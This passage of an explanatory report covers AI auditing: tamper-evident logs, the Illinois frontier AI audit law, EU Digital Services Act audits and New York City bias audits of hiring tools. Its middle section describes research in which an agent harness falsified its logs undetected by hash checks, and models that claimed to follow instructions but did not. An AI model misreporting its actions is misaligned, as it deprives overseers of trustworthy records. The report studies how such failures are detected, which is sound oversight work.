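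These proofs are still at the research stage. *VeriLoRA* (2025) traces their development from GPT-2, a small early language model, to models with 13 billion parameters. At that size, each proof takes just under 15 minutes, according to *Hollow-LLM Attack*, so proving 1,000 CV scores one after another could take about ten days. An auditor could instead choose 60 logged scores at random afterwards. If all 60 proofs were valid, the auditor could be 95% confident that another model had produced fewer than 5% of the scores. The supplier would need to be able to repeat its calculations exactly for this to work.

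The CV-ranking company does not have the weights, so it cannot use any of the three methods itself. Unless its supplier offers one of them, the company can only rerun its test CVs and check whether the results change.

### Whether an unaltered record is true and complete

A hash chain protects an entry only after it is written, so if the tool loses a CV and never logs it, the chain will still be valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

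An accurate log entry may also be irrelevant to the auditor's question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the recording duty in Article 12 of the AI Act and still fail as evidence of human oversight. If a recruiter clicked "confirm" beside a rejection, the log records the click but not whether the recruiter read the CV.

The problem is worse for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions with software tools. The program that runs the agent, called a harness, usually writes the only record of what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 harnesses and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the harness. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify its log as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written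 in another 14, and all 28 logs passed the hash chain check.

Records can also be incomplete without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left rejected model replies out of its record in 19 of 28 runs. Careful reading is a weak safeguard. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, the AI reader that best told altered records from clean ones detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

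A second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues placed software outside the harness to log the programs the agent started and the messages to and from the model. They compared the two records in both directions to find messages that the harness had left out or invented. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Whoever runs the outside software could falsify its log too, so the researchers obtained the model supplier's copies of all 708 requests, which matched the outside log exactly. The agents did only short coding tasks.

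An auditor could check the CV-ranking tool in a similar way. If the employer's recruitment system shows 4,812 applications for March and the tool's log has 4,790, the auditor knows to look for 22 missing CVs. The supplier's bills could provide another count. But a CV that never reached any of these systems would still go unnoticed.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a company's own log cannot settle whether a violation happened, because a log that left one out could look exactly the same as a log from a period without any. They therefore want the parties to agree before the audit which policy and period a claim covers, which records would settle it, and who writes each record.

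In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. If the approval log is complete, one such email without an approval disproves the claim. If the firm has lost the approval records for the hour when the email was sent, the auditor should report that the question cannot be settled, because the email may have been approved. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs an independent record of every email sent, such as the mail server's.

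A model's own description of its work is weaker evidence than any of these logs. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) reports that six older models never followed an instruction to read files one by one, even when they had said they would. This 0% compliance rate comes from sessions with the prompt "check these files". When the prompt ruled out reading in batches, four of the six complied at least 90% of the time. The headline figure is therefore unreliable, but the experiments show that a log of a model's actions can contradict the model's own account.

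### Keeping records and deleting personal data

For an AI hiring system, a record with everything an auditor might want would contain the CVs of thousands of rejected applicants. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than necessary and to keep it no longer than necessary. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) applies both principles to the records kept under the Act.

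Deletion can also break a hash chain, because each fingerprint depends on the one before it. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the personal content and computing the chain from the decisions and fingerprints of the content. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the erasure, and the chain still passes the check. Ojewale and colleagues similarly suggest logging fingerprints and redacted summaries, and keeping the full records under stricter access controls.

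After the CV is erased, an auditor can confirm that the tool scored it on 3 March and that a recruiter rejected it, but cannot tell whether the score was reasonable. If the applicant still has the exact file, the auditor could match its fingerprint to the log and run the CV through the tool again. However, anyone with the file and access to the log could do the same matching and discover that the person had applied, so the fingerprint may itself count as personal data.

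As a reasonable compromise, the CV-ranking company could keep scores, versions and fingerprints for as long as applicants can bring discrimination claims, and delete most CVs earlier. It could keep complete records for a random sample of vacancies, with restricted access. Before deleting the other CVs, it should calculate selection rates for women and men and let an outsider check them against the CVs. Otherwise, later auditors would have to trust the company's rates.

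## Laws that require an independent audit

Few laws require a company to open its records to an outside auditor. The AI Act does not require this for the CV-ranking tool, because the provider of a recruitment system assesses its own compliance. New York City requires a narrow bias audit of hiring tools. Two broader laws apply to much larger companies. Illinois will require yearly audits of the biggest AI developers from 2028, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires them of the biggest online platforms and search engines. Neither law covers a company of 12 people, but the Illinois law may well cover the supplier of its model.

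### Whom the Illinois law covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The act requires audits only of large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

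The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with weapons such as biological weapons, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A biased CV ranking would not qualify, regardless of how many applicants it affected.

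From 1 January 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer handles ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

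### What the Illinois auditor receives and reports

The Illinois Act requires a third-party audit of a developer's "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which contains the duties on frameworks, risk summaries and truthful statements. This is narrower than the description by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), which calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The audit leaves out Section 15, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and Section 20, which protects whistleblowers. An auditor will look at incidents only as far as the company's framework covers them. Yet Illinois could accept a federal law as a substitute for its own rules only if that law also required audits of incident reporting.

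The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who must meet conditions on independence and competence. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. To protect trade secrets or security, it may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove materials, and require the work to be done on its premises. Developers have good reason to fear leaks, but an auditor who cannot keep copies will find it harder to defend a disputed finding, and a later reviewer will have little to check. The Act does not mention staff interviews or model tests, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a safety test would have to argue that access to the model was reasonably necessary.

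The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. The report lists the people involved, the methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

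The Act requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not specify whether an audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance, or what period it must cover. The duties to have a framework and to commission audits begin on the same day, so the first auditors may have only a few months of conduct to examine.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in that version too. The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports held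 by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the Act provides no clear way to do so.

Only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company violates the law if it fails to commission an audit or breaches its own framework. A critical audit report is not in itself a violation, and the company has no duty to follow the auditor's recommendations. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue. A published report of a material deviation might worry the company more, since it would give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a case.

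### How far the Illinois audit reaches the models

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model on questions about making biological weapons, and to withhold any model that answers more than 60% correctly. It then releases a model with a reported score of 55%. The auditor can check that the test took place before the release, that the score was 55% and that the responsible managers reviewed it. If the score was actually 65%, the auditor has found a material deviation. But the auditor has no criterion for judging whether 60% is too high or the questions too easy, because the Act leaves the thresholds to the developer.

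The audit therefore mainly checks whether a company keeps its own promises. Breaking a promise can lead to a penalty, and a vague promise is hard to break, so developers have some reason to write vague frameworks. A company that promised only to "consider appropriate testing" could pass more easily than one that promised a specific test and missed it once. Companies must publish and justify changes, which makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly but does not stop them from writing a weak one at the start.

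Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor must judge compliance with that rule too. This gives the auditor the best basis for examining the model itself as well as the paperwork. For example, if the developer has told the public that its model gives no meaningful help with cyberattacks, the auditor can compare this statement with the unredacted test results and can argue for running further tests. A mistaken statement about a model's abilities does not break the rule if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

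One argument for the Illinois approach is that nobody yet knows the right thresholds, and any number in a statute would soon be out of date. This is a good reason to let developers set the criteria at first, but a favourable report based on those criteria doesn't prove that the model is safe.

The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit requirement in California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, though another firm, DLA Piper, describes the two laws as similar to the Illinois law in scope and substance. Both require a developer to publish and follow a framework, but neither requires an outsider to confirm each year that it has done so. California has since created a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

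### The audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The DSA covers online services that carry or organise other people's content. Its strictest rules apply to very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of them must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers the DSA's duties, such as those on illegal content, advertising, recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what users see) and the protection of children. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* reports 178 obligations in the first round, though some apply only to certain kinds of service.

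The platform must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The Commission's delegated regulation on these audits requires reasonable assurance. The auditor's conclusion on compliance with each obligation is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the auditor then gives an overall opinion on the same scale. One negative conclusion generally makes the overall opinion negative.

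Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend improvements. The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report, in which it sets out what it will do or explains why it rejects a recommendation and what it will do instead. It must publish this document along with the audit report.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated the AI chatbot ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms, bringing the number of covered services to 28. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), all three must comply by January 2027. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the audits will apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users.

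Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, also makes the DSA's risk assessments, safeguards and audits the first point of entry for assessing AI systems built into very large platforms or search engines. If LinkedIn added its own tool for ranking applicants, for example, officials would start with LinkedIn's DSA documents. How much they learned about the tool would depend on whether the auditor had looked at it.

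### What the DSA auditors found

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the most detailed count. KPMG, an accounting firm, sells assurance services, so it has an interest in the audits' reputation. The first-round service counts below are calculated from the report's percentages.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a report | 19 | 23 |
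| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's earlier article *From regulation to reality* counted 18 negative reports in the first round. That count probably included the two services that KPMG later recorded as having no overall opinion.

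Most services failed overall, although auditors reached negative conclusions on few obligations. This is expected when a single failure decides the result. If a service had 100 obligations and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The real chance of avoiding them all is higher because failures cluster in particular services. Readers can learn very little from an overall negative opinion about how badly a platform performed, so they need the conclusions on each obligation.

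The improvement between the rounds is also less certain than it looks. The three shares for obligations add up to 100%, so they leave out the cases in which the auditor could not reach a conclusion. Four of the services in the second round were new. When an auditor gave a single conclusion for a whole article of the DSA, KPMG counted it once for every obligation in that article. This may partly explain why Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the largest share of them in 2025.

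Auditors were most critical when assessing specific duties. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. Negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%. On the much broader duty to reduce systemic risks, only 9% of conclusions were negative, while 30% were positive and 43% were positive with comments. Auditors reached no conclusion in the remaining cases. KPMG attributes the many comments to the broad and subjective interpretation of the risk duties.

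For recommender systems, the share of negative conclusions fell from between 13% and 25%, depending on the obligation, to zero. These obligations require services to explain the main factors behind recommendations in plain language, let users adjust them where the service offers options, and provide at least one version that does not rely on profiling. An auditor can check these by reading the terms and using the service. Several auditors still wanted clearer explanations of how much each factor counts. Harm from recommendations falls under the broad risk duties, so a positive conclusion on transparency does not mean that the recommendations are harmless.

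Although these companies have large compliance departments, no service had internal controls good enough for its auditor to judge the recommender duties from them alone. The auditors either tested results directly or combined those tests with a review of the controls. At the online retailer Zalando, controls were never sufficient to support an opinion on any obligation.

### Who the auditors were, and what critics say

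The auditors include large accounting and consulting firms. Google used Ernst & Young for its second audit, and FTI Consulting audited the pornography site Pornhub. The social network X replaced FTI with BDO after the first round. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), FTI had been more critical of X than other auditors were of their clients, including on duties that the Commission was already investigating.

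In the second round, BDO reached no negative conclusion on any of X's obligations, though its overall opinion was negative because of the number of open Commission investigations. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data. The fine does not prove that BDO was wrong, because BDO may have reached no conclusion on the matters under investigation. The change of auditor is still worrying, because a company that can replace a critical auditor can respond to an audit without fixing the problem.

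By contrast, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because so many investigations were under way. KPMG found that ongoing investigations also explained many of the missing conclusions on systemic risk, data access and the protection of children on social media. Auditors have some reason to be cautious, since they may not have all the evidence that the Commission has. But the audits are least informative on the questions that most concern the Commission, which is supposed to be able to use them as a separate check.

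Platforms also influence the criteria. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) includes among the reports' more useful disclosures the compliance benchmarks that platforms defined for themselves. Outsiders can object to a published benchmark, but the platform has still helped decide what counts as compliance. According to KPMG, the reports also differ in how fully they describe the tests. X's 86-page report from 2025 lists the auditor's procedures with their timing and results, while some others do not consistently state how the auditor tested each obligation.

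The rules on children show how outside guidance can help auditors. The DSA requires "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect minors, which gives an auditor few specifics to check. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines under which a platform cannot rely on users to state their own age. Compact, in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, expected auditors to use these non-binding guidelines to challenge platforms in the third round. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that users would move to less safe sites and that checks threatened adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant for a second year (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). The repeat finding suggests that a negative opinion does not by itself make a platform change.

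Some third-round reports had not appeared by the start of December 2026. Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who examined audits of profiling, recommender and advertising duties, also observe that little is known about how well the audits ensure compliance. The Commission may learn more from the DSA review it opened on 4 December 2026. According to *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026), it gave the public six weeks to comment on matters including what role outside groups should play in enforcement.

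### The two laws compared

| | Illinois | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | The DSA's duties, partly through benchmarks that the platform defines |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit; limits on notes, copies and location allowed | All relevant data and premises; answers to questions |
| Assurance | Level not stated | Reasonable |
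| Result | Description of compliance and material deviations | Positive, positive with comments or negative |
| Company's response | None required | Implementation report within one month |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Audit and implementation reports within three months, with redactions |
| Regulators' copy | Redacted | Complete |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

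The DSA is stronger on most of these points, and the most important difference may be in what regulators receive. When a platform removes confidential passages from the public version of the report, the Commission still receives the full report with the reasons for the removal. Officials in Illinois may have to judge a developer's redactions without seeing the redacted text.

Illinois's audit criteria could be more precise than the DSA's if developers write specific frameworks. A rule such as "Withhold any model that scores above 60%" is easier to audit than a requirement for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risk. But the DSA results suggest that auditors in Illinois will be most useful for finding late publications, skipped tests and missing approvals, and much less able to decide whether a safeguard is sufficient.

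An audit report on its supplier would be of limited use to the CV-ranking company. The report could show that the supplier manages catastrophic risks as promised, but it would not cover selection rates for women and men, and probably not unannounced changes to the model.

### Proposals in California and Congress

AB 1, a bill introduced in California's legislature on 7 December 2026, would go further than Illinois. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, defined as those spending over $100 million a year on frontier research and development. If the state kept control of the assignments, developers could not replace an evaluator who criticized them, as X replaced its auditor. Developers would also have to assess catastrophic risks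 before using a new model internally and report critical incidents within 24 hours. The bill would extend the state's AI rules to more companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). The legislature has not yet voted on it.

A federal law could block both the California bill and the Illinois audits. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it, and the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. If Congress passed the draft as written during 2027, Illinois developers might not face their first audit until 2030. However, a court could decide that an audit of published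 promises does not regulate model development.

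## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Because the city's rules supply the formula, auditors do not have to decide what "appropriate" or "reasonable" means. The law is therefore a good test of whether requiring a measured outcome produces better evidence than requiring a documented process.

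### Whom and what the law covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use a tool to screen people for a job or a promotion. For an employer, the job must be based in a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law covers screening at any stage of hiring, but not searches of a CV database for people who have not applied. The companies that make the tools have no duties under the law, partly because many are outside the city's jurisdiction. The CV-ranking company's customers in New York are therefore responsible for the audit, though they will probably ask the company to arrange it, which the law allows.

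The law defines an automated employment decision tool as one that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a ranking, that is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this phrase narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

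An employer that uses a CV-ranking tool to pick the 20 highest-scoring applicants for interviews therefore needs an audit, but an employer that uses the same tool and tells its recruiters to give the score less weight than work experience does not. An outsider cannot easily see whether the recruiters follow that instruction.

For the law to cover a tool, a computer must also at least partly choose the inputs and their weights. A formula in which a person sets the points for experience and degrees would fall outside the law. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with people working under the law, points out that this excludes even deliberately discriminatory weights if someone set them by hand.

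Any person or group capable of impartial judgment may carry out the audit. They must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and they must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors.

Before using the tool, the employer must publish the date of the audit and a summary of the results on its website. The summary must explain the data and give the number of applicants, rates and ratios for each group. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, through its website, the job advertisement, email or post. The employer does not have to send the audit to the city, which keeps no central collection of audits.

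### Selection rates, scoring rates and the impact ratio

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply to a New York employer that uses the CV-ranking tool, and 80 men and 45 women move forward. The selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

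Selection rate for men = 80 ÷ 200 = 40%

Selection rate for women = 45 ÷ 150 = 30%

Impact ratio for women = 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

Women moved forward at three-quarters the rate of men, but with so few applicants, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time.

For tools that score applicants, the rule instead uses a scoring rate, the share of a group scoring above the median for the whole sample. This measure can miss a serious problem, because half of all applicants score above the median but employers seldom interview that many. Suppose 100 of the 200 men and 75 of the 150 women score above it. Both rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the recruiter then interviews only the 35 highest scorers, and 28 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 4.7% for women, a ratio of 0.33. A good auditor would report that ratio, but the rule's minimum requirements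 for scoring tools do not include it.

The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. In one of DCWP's worked examples, which combines data on 2,571 applicants to several employers, the ratio for women is 0.98 and every racial or ethnic group has a ratio of at least 0.84. But Native American women have a ratio of only 0.79, with 7 of 17 selected. Separate ratios for sex and race would not have shown this. However, the group is so small that selecting one more woman would have raised its ratio to 0.90.

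Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 17 women are 0.7% of DCWP's sample, so the auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8 in the example. The published summary must still justify the omission and give the group's size and rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

Small groups can also distort other groups' ratios. If the employer selected three of four applicants in one group, every other group's rate would be divided by that group's 75%, so a group with a 40% rate would have a ratio of 0.53. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that analysts studying discrimination traditionally choose the comparison group before seeing the data, and that choosing it afterwards undermines the statistics.

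Local Law 144 does not require impact ratios for age, disability or religion. The first American settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under the law would not have had to test for age bias.

### Missing, pooled and test data

If the sex or ethnicity of some applicants is unknown, the auditor excludes them from the ratios and reports how many there were. The city forbids auditors to infer the missing information, for example from names, but according to Groves and colleagues, they often do. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were men because about half the national population is. Making the same assumption about the selected applicants would give a ratio of 1.00 however the tool treated men and women.

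An employer may rely on an audit that combines data from several employers using the same tool, but only if that employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The employers do not have to be hiring for similar jobs. Combining their data can hide a problem, as happens when a second employer's data is added to the example above.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
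|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 80 of 200 (40%) | 45 of 150 (30%) | 0.75 (women) |
| Second employer | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.83 (men) |
| Both together | 180 of 600 (30%) | 195 of 650 (30%) | 1.00 |

The first employer could truthfully publish the combined ratio of 1.00, and an applicant would have no way to discover the 0.75.

If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, such as invented CVs. DCWP has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set standards for test data, but the summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from.

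The law does not specify which months or regions an audit must include, even when plenty of real data is available. The employer should explain any such limits, but one auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules let auditors decide how to gain access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit remains valid for a year, even if the supplier replaces the model the next day.

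### No passing ratio

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires no action on a bad result, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 may keep using the tool. The 0.8 figure often cited in discussions of the law comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal hiring guidelines. Under this rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate but does not prove illegal discrimination, since the employer may be able to show that its criteria are relevant to the job. A higher ratio does not rule out discrimination either.

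Employers have a reason to hide bad results. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) argue that a published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a case, so lawyers may consider it safer to break the city's law. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and note that discrimination cases can cost much more.

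The federal risk may have fallen since then. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. But Local Law 144 leaves applicants' right to sue intact, and the city's human rights commission enforces a separate discrimination law.

### The search of employers' websites

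Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, as a job seeker would. The employers were randomly sampled from a list of mostly companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

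Nobody knows how many of the employers used a tool that the law covers, so the lack of published audits from about 95% of them doesn't show that they broke the law. If 5% of the employers, or about 20, used such a tool, then 18 published audits would be nearly full compliance. If half did, compliance would be about 9%. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding no published audit, and only some of them would be breaches.

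| Why a student might find nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to publish it | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
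| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It published the material in an obscure place | Possibly, because audit results must be clear and conspicuous |

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that break the law. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices emailed to applicants. When the researchers surveyed the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them, but the survey did not test whether they were right.

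The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. According to Wright and colleagues, however, auditors in the companion interview study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with two low ratios before the students began their search. Selective publication is a plausible explanation for the good results, but the researchers could not confirm it without the missing reports.

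The sample was mainly employers offering professional jobs, and the search took place within about four months of the start of enforcement, so the study is a poor guide to compliance in other sectors, such as retail, or in 2026. A missing notice remains hard to interpret because the difficulty comes from the law's definition of a covered tool.

### The auditors' accounts

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, lawyers and consultants. Several complained that the law's definition of a covered tool was too open to interpretation. Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it.

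Auditors had trouble getting data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and some vendors cited confidentiality agreements or trade secrets as reasons not to share them. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get enough data for a proper audit. Another described clients who did not record applicants' sex or ethnicity and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. Some employers had another department in the company do the audit and called it independent.

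These interviews can show how an audit goes wrong, but they can't establish how often that happens. Only 16 of the 42 people invited took part, some auditors with published reports declined, and the participants had a commercial interest in stricter demand for audits. Their accounts of unpublished results are still valuable because a search of public websites could not have found those results.

### The state's check on enforcement

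In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how well DCWP enforced the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

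DCWP found one problem among 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that DCWP had missed. Two sets of auditors applying suitable criteria should get closer results than one and 17, although careless checking by DCWP could explain much of the gap. The 17 are only potential breaches, and one company may account for several.

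The state auditors, unlike the students, could examine DCWP's own work. But they were assessing the agency, so their findings do not show whether any hiring tool was biased or how many employers in the city break the law. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog that reposted the Comptroller's summary, notes that DCWP had particular trouble identifying non-compliance when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit.

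Complaints are unlikely to fill this gap, because DCWP asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice would usually not know.

### Changes since the state audit

The city has since changed its enforcement more than its rules. According to DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits, DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement across the agency's work. *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic and employment decision tools affect employees.

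Even with these steps, employers still decide whether their tools are covered. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the agency's page on the law, still refers employers to the 2021 law and the 2023 rule. More inspectors could question employers about their decisions, but an applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website is in the same position as in 2023.

### A precise formula without a list of who must use it

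Two competent auditors with the same data should calculate the same impact ratio under Local Law 144, but one cannot expect the same agreement about "appropriate accuracy" under the AI Act. However, the formula yields no evidence when an employer decides that the law does not cover its tool, and Local Law 144 does not require the employer to record its reasons. The AI Act is stronger here, because a provider that relies on the exception for low-risk systems must document why the exception applies.

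Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that gives applicants a score or ranking, however the employer uses it, and require employers to submit audits in a standard format to a common collection. This would remove most of the uncertainty about coverage, though outsiders would still not know which employers use such a system. The city could also require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses one. Failing to declare would itself be a breach, and an inspector could check a declaration against the employer's software contracts. But many employers with nothing to report would have to file a form.

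### The case for the law

Defenders of the law can point to the audits it has produced despite these faults. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 bias audits made public by early November 2024. The audits were difficult to find and archive without a central collection, but researchers can now compare their methods and results. Some vendors published audits even though the law did not require them to.

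The law also gave auditors a chance to develop their methods. One organisation that Groves and colleagues interviewed followed the international assurance standard ISAE 3000. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm built to simplify compliance. One auditor called the law "the first pancake", because first attempts are usually bad but make later ones better. Several said their clients had begun to take a wider interest in managing AI.

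Some employers stopped using the tools in New York even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. The effect on applicants is unknown because human recruiters may be more biased than the software, and employers do not have to publish recruiters' selection rates.

Anyone can use the published numbers to recalculate an employer's impact ratios and notice an omitted group. But outsiders cannot check those numbers against the applications, because the employer and its vendor keep the underlying data.

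## Who may audit: independence and competence

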